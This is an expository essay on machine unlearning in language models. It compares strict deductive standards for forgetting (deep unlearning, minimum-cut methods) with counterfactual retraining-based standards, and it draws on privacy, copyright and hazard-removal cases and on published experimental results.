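# Whether Privacy, Copyright and Hazard Removal Need Different Standards of Forgetting in Language Models

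## What it means for a language model to forget, and what can still be inferred

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen information. People ask for it when the information is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Unlearning is harder than ordinary deletion because a language model that has lost a fact can often infer it again from other information it holds or from something a user types in. An unlearning request therefore raises the questions of how to remove the information and how far the request extends to whatever would let the model recover it.

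### Why a model is not a database

An administrator can delete a customer's address from a database by erasing the row that holds it, which leaves the rest of the table unchanged. A language model doesn't store its training text in separate records. Training runs a huge body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. Each passage slightly changes many parameters, which also carry traces of many other passages. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly locate a single training example in the parameters and remove it.

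The training data, on the other hand, do behave like a database. A developer can remove the examples or facts that a request names (the *forget set*) and train a new model from scratch on the rest. This *retrained model* is unaffected by the forget set because it never processed it. Researchers often call it the "gold standard" and judge cheaper methods by how closely they match it. But retraining a large model for every request is usually too expensive. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, suggests that companies could collect requests and satisfy them together at the next scheduled retraining.

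Besides the cost, unlearning is difficult because someone must first decide what belongs in the forget set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request may concern a fact or an ability that nobody can trace to particular training records. Liu, writing in 2024, gives the example of the fact that Joe Biden is president, which appears in so many news articles, books, casual messages and blog posts that a developer would struggle to find every occurrence. Liu also asks whether forgetting Biden should mean forgetting the color of his cat.

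Even if the developer does find everything, the retrained model still has its *retained knowledge*, meaning everything a model still knows after unlearning, and it can generalize from that. Bogen and colleagues write that a model may still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognizable Mickey, apparently because the data include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

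### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can mean either removal or suppression. *Removal* ends the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters. *Suppression* makes chosen content less likely to appear in outputs, even if the parameters still encode it. Retraining from scratch without that data is removal. Filtering the model's answers before a user sees them is suppression, and so, usually, is further training that steers the model away from a topic. Liu describes an attempt at suppression through training, in which researchers had GPT-4 write alternative continuations for passages about Harry Potter, so that he studied baking instead of magic, and used them to train another model to lose its familiarity with the books.

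Most methods that developers now use to make language models forget only suppress knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, classifies most techniques that adjust the parameters by further training as suppression, because the knowledge may persist and an unusual prompt may bring it out. True forgetting would have to withstand even an attacker who can inspect the parameters, and the survey considers it an open problem. Xu and colleagues add that a model's refusal to answer does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

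Suppression and removal don't accomplish the same thing. Suppressing an output leaves the data's influence in the model, which matters if a law requires a company to stop using the data. If the harm lies in the content itself, removing that influence may not be enough, because the model may still be able to produce the same content in another way. A filter that blocks a person's address also has to store the address, or something close to it, to recognize it.

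### Facts that follow and facts that lead back

It is easy to speak loosely of the "inferable consequences" of a deleted fact. The phrase covers two relations that run in opposite directions. Take a model that has learned five facts about an invented family:

- Ida is Nora's daughter.
- Ida's father is Tomas.
- Nora's husband is Tomas.
- Nora's brother is Paul.
- Ida's uncle is Paul.

Suppose someone asks a developer to make a model forget that Ida is Nora's daughter, and the developer removes only that fact. The model still contains the facts that Tomas is Ida's father and Nora's husband. These are *supporting facts*, which remain in the model and allow a removed fact to be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern, with the rule that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Anyone who can get the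 two facts about Tomas out of the model can deduce the deleted one. Wu and colleagues call this kind of deletion superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough supporting facts to block the deduction.

That Paul is Ida's uncle is a *consequence*, because it follows from the removed fact once we add that Paul is Nora's brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) studies such consequences in knowledge editing, a neighboring field that aims to replace one fact in a model with another. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, the person's siblings ought to change as well. Some edits have many more consequences than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country, the city's language and much else, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would change little. When Cohen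 and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models, the methods generally changed the target fact but often failed to change what followed from it.

Deleting a fact from a language model doesn't determine which of its consequences should also be removed, whereas replacing it with a new fact determines what the new consequences should be. If the model can identify Paul as Ida's uncle only by deriving this from the deleted fact, it should lose that ability too. But the training data may have included a wedding speech in which Paul calls Ida his niece. The model would then have independent evidence that he is her uncle, and it is not obvious why a request about Nora should remove that knowledge.

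Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* between editing research, which works forward from a changed premise to its effects, and deep unlearning, which works backward from a target to the premises that support it. In their example from the Harry Potter books, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

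The direction matters because the two kinds of leftover facts do different harm. If enough supporting facts stay, the deleted fact can be deduced from them, and the person who asked for the deletion can reasonably say it was not carried out. If only a consequence stays, the deleted fact may remain out of reach. Knowing that Paul is Ida's uncle does not tell us who her mother is, since Paul could be Tomas's brother. The two categories overlap. "Nora is Ida's mother" both follows from the deleted fact and implies it, and if a model retains the facts that Paul is Ida's uncle and Nora's brother, they strongly suggest that Nora is her mother. The deductions can also be wrong. Nora could be Ida's stepmother, in which case the rule about husbands and fathers gives the wrong answer. But a guess that is usually right can do much the same harm as a proof to someone who wants to keep a family tie private.

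A model can also use general patterns to infer something about a person or thing without having stored any fact about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who removes a person's records by retraining a model from scratch, but still trains it on the records of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and some demographic details, and the model combines these with what it learned about the others to produce a statement about the person's health. The developer has no supporting fact to delete, because the inference rests on regularities across thousands of other people's records and on the details the user supplied.

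### Three requests

Three invented requests show how these inferences arise in practice.

Nora, a private person, asks a company to make its model forget that her home town is Tarnmouth. The developer removes every document that connects her with the town and retrains the model. The retrained model can still link Nora to her brother Paul, a local politician who grew up in Tarnmouth, according to his public biography. Siblings usually grow up in the same place, so the model can infer Nora's home town. Preventing that inference would mean removing information about Paul, who hasn't asked for this and may want voters to know where he comes from. Even that might not be enough if Nora writes online. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reports that language models could infer many personal attributes, including location and age, from a person's ordinary posts, even after anonymization tools had removed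 the explicit clues. There is little reason to expect today's models to be worse at this.

Suppose a novelist asks that a model forget her novel, and the forget set is the book's full text. The model can still infer the ending by combining a review that mentions the narrator has been lying about her brother's death with a reader's page that lists the characters in the last chapter. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning methods, tests a similar situation. Its forget set for books is the Harry Potter series, and the material to keep comes from a fan-written encyclopedia about the series. It also includes questions drawn from the novels, to check that a method has removed knowledge of their content as well as their wording. To pass, a model must lose what it learned from the novels but keep what it learned from the encyclopedia, although the two overlap. Whether the novelist's request has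 been met depends on whether she asked for the removal of her sentences or her story.

In the last case, a developer wants its own model to forget a hazardous procedure. The developer deletes every description of the procedure it can find, but the model has still learned ordinary science, including how families of similar substances behave, and may be able to use it to reconstruct a missing step. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of high school chemistry would be overbroad. They add that a formula is still a long way from a finished substance.

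*Connecting the Dots* (2024) offers experimental evidence for this sort of reconstruction. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance between a place labeled only "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away from it. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and use what it already knew about France to answer questions such as what people commonly eat there. The researchers meant the city to represent a dangerous fact censored from the training data, and the distances to represent the hints left behind. The analogy is loose, because the model saw about 5,000 statements per hidden city, all about the city itself, and a hazardous procedure has many more parts than a location does. The researchers also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complex structures. Yet they tested models that are now several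 generations old and did not let them reason step by step, as current models routinely do, so the result is better read as a lower bound on what models can infer.

### From data protection to copyright and safety

Unlearning began with requests like Nora's. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and by that October Google had removed 171,183 links. The following year Cao and Yang named the new field in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to forget a piece of data and its "lineage", everything computed from it, so that the system would run "as if the data had never existed". They wanted this for privacy, but also to clean up recommendation systems with wrong entries and security software that attackers had fed false examples.

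"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" already raised inference as a concern, citing research in which an attacker used a medical dosing model and a few demographic details to infer a patient's genetic markers with accuracy as high as 75%. But the paper aimed to remove only the deleted data and their lineage, meaning whatever was derived from them. This aim did not cover other people's records from which someone might infer the deleted item.

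The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, passed in 2016 and in force from 2018, gave people the right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers commonly read this right as covering trained models as well as stored data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is disputed. Early unlearning research dealt mostly with systems that sort inputs into fixed categories, such as dog or cat. Language models can write almost anything, and people began to ask for control over what they write. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early attempt to make a language model forget a series of books, tested the result with 300 prompts designed to reveal any remaining familiarity with them. Researchers soon proposed using the same techniques on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Bogen and colleagues counted 428 papers on unlearning posted in 2024 up to early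 December, more than in all earlier years together. Of the 790 papers since 2016, only 106 mentioned the European regulation or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts.

The term now covers several aims, which Liu sorts into two groups: revoking access to private or copyrighted data, and correcting a model that has learned something undesirable. The two groups largely share techniques, but they may need different measures of success.

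The three requests put that assumption in doubt. Each needs a *consistency standard*, a rule for which inferences to or from a removed item must also disappear. If the rule is too narrow, a single question could still reveal Nora's town. If it is too broad, it causes *collateral loss*, the loss of knowledge or abilities that nobody asked to remove, such as Paul's biography, the reviews of the novel or a school subject. One rule could govern all three cases, which would be simpler to test and harder to evade. Or the rule could depend on the reason for the request, because the kind of inference that defeats Nora's purpose may give the novelist no grounds for complaint.

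## The view that a fact is forgotten only when it can no longer be deduced

Under the strictest consistency standard, a model has forgotten a fact only if it cannot rebuild it from the knowledge it retains. This applies whatever the reason for removal, whether the fact is Nora's home town, the ending of a novel or a step in a hazardous procedure. The researchers who defend this rule mostly build and test unlearning methods, and they focus on the person trying to extract the fact, who gains as much from a model that supplies the pieces as from one that states it.

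In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) warn that people will stop trusting unlearning if a model loses the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains information about the mountain's crater and how craters form. They want a method to take apart the knowledge that supports a fact as well as the fact itself.

### A definition in terms of deduction

Wu and colleagues gave the rule a formal version in 2024. Let K be the set of facts that a model holds before unlearning, and R a set of logical rules, such as the rule about husbands and fathers in Nora's family. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and every further fact that the rules yield from it, in one step or several. A method that tries to unlearn a fact k will remove some set of facts U. It deeply unlearns k if

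k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

which means that nobody can derive k by applying the rules to the facts that are left. If the method removes k but the rules bring it back, the unlearning is superficial. (The term has a second use. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, also call unlearning superficial when it erases irrelevant knowledge by accident.)

In Nora's family, removing only the fact that Ida is her daughter fails the test. Removing either of the two facts about Tomas as well would pass. Removing both would also pass, but the model would lose a fact unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues therefore define a *minimal* deep unlearning set as one that blocks the deduction and contains no smaller set that would also block it. There are two such sets here, each containing the fact that Ida is Nora's daughter and one of the facts about Tomas. Both are equally minimal, so the developer can't use the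 definition to choose between removing the fact that Nora is married to Tomas and the fact that he is Ida's father.

The definition also depends on which rules go into R. Wu and colleagues used strict rules about kinship, but people infer much of what they know about each other from evidence that falls short of proof. Wei and colleagues mention a chief executive whose position a reader could guess from reports that she runs operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. They replace the rules with an adversary who examines all the knowledge left in the model and rates how strongly that knowledge supports the target fact. A method succeeds if the rating stays below a chosen threshold. This is closer to how facts leak in practice, but it turns a yes-or-no test into a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how good a guess to allow.

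### Early evidence that methods fail the test

To measure deep unlearning, Wu and colleagues invented a network of 100 people spanning four generations. It contained 400 facts about family ties, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one family tie from others. They had considered real data but found it too incomplete. For example, one database listed some countries as neighbors of others but not the reverse. They trained four models on the invented facts, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and then used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 family facts separately.

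Wu and colleagues scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured against whichever minimal set it came closest to completing. *Accuracy* is the share of all the other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the model worse at producing the chosen text, did best. When they pushed it to a recall of at least 0.8 on Llama2-7b, the model lost on average 23% of the other facts in the attempt to remove a single one. That fact may still be deducible, because up to 20% of the minimal set can remain at that recall.

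The same method could remove just the target with little damage. The stricter goal caused the extra damage, since removing a single fact sometimes meant removing more than ten others. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts, which most resembled the target. These models are small and several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but they showed that even one fact is hard to remove by this standard.

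Wei and colleagues then moved from invented families to real facts, taking 200 from an encyclopedic database and using several methods to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, unlearn them. Afterwards they asked each model about related facts, collected the ones it still affirmed with reasonable confidence, and used another model, o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how well these supported the target fact. In most cases, counting the related facts made unlearning look at least 20% less effective, and in more than half of the settings the drop exceeded 30%. Three doctoral students independently rated 50 of the examples, and their average scores correlated strongly with o4-mini's.

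One of their cases shows how far this version of the rule can extend. A model no longer assigned high confidence to the claim that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retained the claims that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two claims. This was a good guess, but an architect doesn't design everything a client owns, and a kinship rule would not have allowed the inference. A standard that prevents such inferences has to remove many facts that only hint at the target.

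Wei and colleagues also found a tradeoff between forgetting a target fact and remembering the facts near it. When a model kept more than 80% of the nearby facts they checked, it also kept most of the supporting facts, and the target could still be deduced from them. Methods that prevented this deduction usually damaged the model's knowledge of the nearby facts in general.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, extend the scope of a removal request in another direction. If a developer removes the fact that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, they expect the model to fail on a rephrased question, on a question that uses Charles's full name, and on the reversed question of who William's father is. It should also fail when someone asks for the birthday of Charles's son, which tests a consequence of the removed fact rather than a fact that supports it. The model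 may still retain William's date of birth, but it should no longer be able to derive that date from a question about Charles's son.

Wang, Jing and colleagues found that, across 15 unlearning methods, models could still recall paraphrased answers and still held the target facts in their intermediate layers, the stages of computation between the question and the answer. In a 2025 version of the paper, they tracked the correct answer through a model trained with gradient ascent to forget it, and found that the answer rose in the ranking of likely next words in the middle layers. This supports the strict view's claim that a model can fail to answer without having forgotten. But the paper's stated ideal is the retrained model, which is a less demanding standard than the strict rule.

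### Finding the cheapest cut

If a developer has to remove supporting facts, it makes sense to remove as few valuable ones as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published by Wang and colleagues in September 2026, presents a method for doing this in current models, called Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC). DUMIC only decides what goes into the forget set, and an existing unlearning algorithm then trains the model to forget it.

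DUMIC begins by searching for *supporting paths*, chains of facts that connect the two entities in the target fact. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, DUMIC starts with Ron and prompts the model for facts about him. Every person or thing in the answer becomes a candidate for the next link. DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words, to find names that are represented there but missing from the answer. It then queries the model about whether each candidate has a relation to Ron and, if so, which one. It repeats the process from each new name until a chain reaches Ginny or a set length.

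A chain can connect Ron to Ginny without showing that they are siblings. For instance, both attend Hogwarts, but so do hundreds of other children. Another language model therefore checks each chain and discards it unless its facts alone support the target. DUMIC also discards facts to which the model being changed doesn't assign enough confidence, since nobody could rely on them in a deduction.

The remaining facts form a network in which each fact is a link weighted by the model's confidence in it. DUMIC looks for the *minimum cut*, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates Ron from Ginny. Confidence serves as a rough measure of a fact's value, on the assumption that removing a low-confidence fact harms the model less.

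Suppose, with invented weights, that the model holds four supporting facts:

- Arthur is Ron's father (0.90).
- Arthur is Ginny's father (0.70).
- Molly is Ron's mother (0.95).
- Molly is Ginny's mother (0.60).

There are two paths, one through each parent, and a cut must break both.

| Supporting facts removed | Cost |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ginny's father; Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30 |
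| Arthur is Ron's father; Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father; Molly is Ron's mother | 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65 |
| Arthur is Ron's father; Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 |
| All four | 3.15 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 1.30, less than half the weight of removing everything. DUMIC adds the two facts in this cut to the forget set, along with the target. If the unlearning works, the model can no longer name Ginny's parents but can still name Ron's.

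The network matters because paths can combine. If the model also contains the fact that Arthur and Molly are married, the 1.50 cut no longer works, because a user could go from Ron to his mother Molly, then to her husband Arthur, and then to his daughter Ginny. The 1.30 cut still works because it removes both links that end at Ginny.

Hiding that Ron and Ginny are siblings requires removing more facts if we add the rest of the family. They have five other brothers, and each supplies a separate path to the deduction, because if Fred is Ron's brother and Ginny's brother, Ron and Ginny are presumably siblings. With two parents and five brothers, a cut has to remove at least seven supporting facts to hide this one. If they are all on Ginny's side, the model loses every fact linking her to her immediate family. Even then, no cut of this kind can remove the hint in her surname, Weasley.

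### What closing the paths costs

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, two models from 2026. They extracted 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter novels and kept those that each model already knew. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets, which made the test hard. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact the search had found, and the targets with only the facts in the minimum cut.

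The forgetting score is 0 when the supporting paths are as strong as before and 1 when every path has failed. It can fall below 0 if the model becomes more confident in the paths. The local knowledge score is the share of nearby facts on which the model gives the same answer as before. The table shows the results on Gemma for negative preference optimization (NPO), an algorithm that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the original model. This version includes a retain term, which also trains the model on material it should keep.

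| Forget set | Number of facts | Forgetting | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only (superficial) | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Full removal almost eliminated the supporting paths but changed the model's answers to four out of five nearby questions. The minimum cut preserved most of the nearby knowledge but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement in forgetting. Results were much better on Qwen, where the minimum cut with the same algorithm raised the forgetting score from 0.555 to 0.883, while local knowledge fell only from 0.948 to 0.891. The trade-off between deep unlearning and keeping nearby knowledge therefore varies a great deal between models.

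Some of the gain on Qwen came from more training. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the same size as the minimum-cut set, its forgetting score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of the cut's apparent improvement. The cut still did better than the enlarged set with all five algorithms they tried, by 0.033 to 0.167, and had lower local knowledge every time.

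Forgetting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. With DUMIC on Qwen, the average score over the five algorithms was 0.9913 for 50 targets, 0.9152 for 100 and 0.7294 for 200. One algorithm's score fell from 0.9962 to 0.4852. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. Even 200 facts is very few, since a company with millions of users could receive that many requests in a day.

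The measure of local knowledge deliberately excludes questions about any supporting fact, because unlearning methods are meant to remove those facts. On Gemma, the minimum cut added 132 facts to the forget set that no request had named, and losing them doesn't lower the score. Someone who wanted the model to know those facts would count them as collateral loss too. Wu and colleagues also left the minimal set out of their accuracy score.

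### Weaker paths are not failed deductions

The forgetting score measures a model's confidence in the facts along each path. Wang and colleagues give the model a multiple-choice question on each supporting fact and score each path by the fact the model is least confident about. If the model gets one fact wrong, or chooses "Unknown", the path counts as broken. Scoring doesn't involve asking the model about the target fact, that Ron and Ginny are siblings, or asking a person to deduce it from the model's answers.

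This makes the score easy to misread. A ruined model can score perfectly. When gradient ascent on Gemma used all the supporting facts as its forget set, forgetting reached 1.000, but local knowledge and the general reasoning score both fell to zero. The score is also an average over paths, while an attacker needs only one intact path. The 100 targets on Qwen had 3,197 verified paths, or about 32 each, so a score of 0.95 could leave one or two intact for every target. By Wu and colleagues' definition, such a target would still be in the deductive closure, so the model would not have forgotten it.

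Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do put multi-step questions to the model in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. The answers depend on the forgotten fact, but the questions don't mention it. For example, if a model should have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. They built questions from six forms of logical argument and tried six unlearning methods on three models. The results depended heavily on the form of argument. One method cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by 80.4% but left it practically unchanged on questions that reason backward from a false conclusion to a false premise, so testing only direct questions would have made the method look successful.

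These questions test whether a supposedly forgotten fact still plays a part in the model's reasoning, but a method can pass them and still let someone assemble the fact from separate answers. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) presents a method that protects the facts around a target. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it got the maximum forgetting score of 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions, while the score for unrelated knowledge fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. These scores don't establish deep unlearning, because if the protected facts include ones that support the target, a user can still ask for them one by one and deduce it. This is the attack that Wu and colleagues had in mind.

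None of this work has shown a model that fully meets the strict rule and remains useful. Some tests cover the supporting facts without attempting the deduction. Others attempt it, but the supporting facts may still be in the model. A convincing experiment would give a skilled person or a strong reasoning model free access to the unlearned model and test whether they could work out the target fact. The judge in Wei and colleagues' study comes closest, but it worked from a fixed list of facts and could not choose its own queries.

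### Does any purpose require this much?

The papers that developed the strict rule cite reasons for unlearning but don't derive the rule from them. Wu and colleagues begin with European data protection law and copyright, and Wang and colleagues mention private information and copyrighted material. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to harmful information, and attribute the poor results of existing methods to their neglect of logically related knowledge. But neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ask whether a person or an author needs a fact to be impossible to deduce, regardless of what the law would let them demand.

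The test material illustrates this gap. That Ron and Ginny are siblings is a fact about a story millions of people know. It isn't private, since the characters are fictional, and it isn't a passage from the books. A novelist might want a model to stop reciting her chapters without caring whether it knows who is related to whom. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study such requests in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* and hold that suppressing a work should not require erasing its author, plot or genre. They wrote 12,088 questions about the content of songs and books to check that a model can still answer them after it stops reproducing the text. One question is where the Dursleys make Harry sleep, and a developer who applied the strict rule to the facts of the story would count the right answer as a failure.

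Narrow requests also cause collateral loss. When Jha and colleagues used a standard search tool to collect the texts for a forget set, Gemma-3-12B lost 39.3% of the passages it could recite from the works in the request and 38.4% of those from works outside it. These losses were accidents that better methods might prevent, whereas the strict rule requires some collateral loss.

That loss can fall on people who never made a request. To hide Nora's home town, DUMIC would remove either her tie to Paul or the fact that he grew up there, whichever the model outputs with lower confidence. For a minor politician, that could easily be the fact about where he grew up. The choice doesn't depend on who a fact is about, whether it is public or who relies on it. The method also tends to keep the facts that the training data repeat most often and remove obscure ones, for which the model may be one of the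 few convenient sources.

The definition also covers only facts inside the model, which limits what any removal can achieve. After the smallest removal in the Weasley example, the model still contains the fact that Arthur is Ron's father. A user who has read elsewhere that Arthur is Ginny's father can combine the two facts to deduce what was removed. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the facts about Ron's parents as well, and in general any fact that would allow such a deduction when combined with something a user might know. The strict rule then has no obvious limit. If it applies only to facts in the model, it offers less protection than the phrase "can no longer be deduced" suggests.

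Defenders of the rule have a good reply to the charge that it ignores purpose. The rule defines what forgetting is, not who is entitled to it. If a company tells Nora that its model has forgotten her home town, and two questions about Paul reveal the town, the company has told her something false, whatever the law required. The novelist's case needs no separate standard. If she wants her sentences gone, her request should name the sentences, and nobody can deduce those from a plot summary. On this account, the purpose helps determine the target, and the same test applies to every target. A single test also stops developers from classifying each request under whichever purpose has the weakest standard. The case for it grows stronger as models get better at reasoning, because a model today may easily follow a chain of clues that a model in 2024 could not.

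They can answer the complaint about third parties too. A minimum cut doesn't require DUMIC to weight facts by confidence. A developer could give Paul's public biography a very high weight and the family tie between him and Nora a low one, and the cut would then remove the tie. This would improve the method, but it doesn't help where every route to the target runs through facts that other people have good reason to keep. The strict rule still requires removing those facts, however valuable they are. Someone also has to set the weights. Deciding whether Nora's privacy outweighs a voter's interest in Paul's childhood means asking why she wants the town forgotten, and a single rule for all cases was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

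## The view that a model may keep any inference it would have made without the data

Under a counterfactual rule, the developer doesn't have to weigh Nora's privacy against a voter's interest in Paul. The developer compares the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forget set, and has met the request if the two behave alike. Since the retrained model could still infer Nora's home town from Paul's biography, the unlearned model may keep that inference, and the developer can keep the biography in the training data.

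Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend this counterfactual rule and want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Their main argument is that the rule gives an objective test, because it requires only a forget set and a model to compare with. They point out that under the strict rule someone has to decide how far the chain of supporting facts extends, and the training data don't determine the answer.

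The counterfactual rule is more permissive than the strict rule on facts, but it can be more demanding on abilities. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The new model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company later has to unlearn the solutions, it could pass many current tests by making the model refuse those particular problems. The counterfactual rule also requires the model to lose whatever part of the general improvement a model retrained without the solutions would lack. The model should keep any ability the retrained model has.

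### How close is close enough

Training involves chance. The order in which the examples come up affects the final parameters, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. Researchers therefore compare the whole range of models that unlearning could produce with the range that retraining could produce. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained model, both of them random. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

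Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. S can be any set of models, such as those that answer "Tarnmouth" when someone asks where Nora grew up. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105, so one probability may exceed the other by about a tenth. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes ε as a limit on how much information about a person anyone can extract. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit on the ratio fails. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

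Suppose that 30% of retrained models would name Tarnmouth. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first inequality allows at most 34% of unlearned models to name it. The second requires at least 26% to name it, so a method can also fail by forgetting too much. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts such over-forgetting as a privacy breach, because the model still differs from the retrained one.

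*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that, under this condition, someone who examines the unlearned model can't draw any conclusion much more accurately than they could from a fully retrained one. They may still be able to draw it quite accurately if the remaining data support it.

### Harm from a finding and harm from a record

The moral case for the rule comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proves that a formal version of this goal can't be achieved, and that a database can threaten even the privacy of people who aren't in it.

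*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a parable. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and her insurance premiums rise. The finding has harmed her, but her premiums would have risen whether or not the study included her data. She may also benefit, if the finding persuades her to join a program to quit. Nobody could prevent this harm without suppressing the finding, so differential privacy guarantees only that a person's chances of harm are about the same whether or not she takes part.

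Differential privacy limits the effect of each person's data in advance, whereas unlearning tries to remove that effect afterwards for those who ask. A model trained with strong differential privacy would need little unlearning. But Liu warns that differential privacy can badly reduce accuracy and that its guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate.

Dwork and nine other researchers applied the argument to a dispute about the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). Critics had used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and locations. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private data as with the older kind, which the critics took as a sign of weak privacy protection. The ten researchers replied that the predictions rested on patterns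 across the population, and that to call them privacy violations would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

They also observed that such a prediction changes if the person moves across the country. But the inference about Nora rests on one relative's biography, and moving wouldn't change it. The smoking argument is a good defense of conclusions drawn from thousands of strangers' records, but a weaker defense of one drawn from her brother's. Defenders of the counterfactual rule can answer that Nora may also ask the developer to remove the documents that name her as Paul's sister. The retrained model would then probably lose the inference, and the rule would require the unlearned model to lose it too.

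Copyright law similarly allows independent creation. In the United States, a work that resembles another infringes copyright only if copying caused the resemblance. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes a 1991 Supreme Court opinion about two poets who, each ignorant of the other, compose identical poems, both of which count as original. The second poet would have written the same poem if the first had written nothing, just as Mary's insurer would have done the same thing if she had contributed nothing.

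Vyas and his coauthors turn this idea into a test that compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to the protected work. For any prompt, the tested model may be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe one to produce something substantially similar to the work, where k is small. If k is 1 and the safe model would do so once in a billion attempts, the limit is twice in a billion.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can meet this condition and still let a user who sends many prompts reconstruct its training data word for word. Cohen's alternative borrows from engineering, where a "clean room" team builds a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. The comparison model is trained on data that excludes the protected work and anything derived from it, including adaptations. If a user would be very unlikely to copy the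 work with that model, copying should also be unlikely with the real one.

### The same arithmetic for a patient and a poison

Suppose a model trained on a woman's medical records puts the probability that she has a certain illness at 0.90. A model retrained without her records has only her town and occupation, which the user supplies. It gives a probability of 0.30 because it has learned from other people's records that the illness is common among workers there. The counterfactual rule therefore requires the unlearned model to give about 0.30, not zero.

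As odds, 0.90 is 9 to 1 and 0.30 is 3 to 7, so her records multiplied the odds that she has the illness by 21. The rule removes that increase. If 3% of the whole population has the illness, her town and occupation had already multiplied the odds by about 14, and the rule leaves that increase in place.

An answer of zero would be inaccurate, since nearly a third of people like her are ill. It could also reveal that she had asked for a deletion, because a user might see 0.30 for each of ten co-workers and zero for her. She may object that 0.30 is ten times the national rate and that an insurer could act on it. Defenders of the view can reply that the insurer could have done so even if she had never shared a record with anyone.

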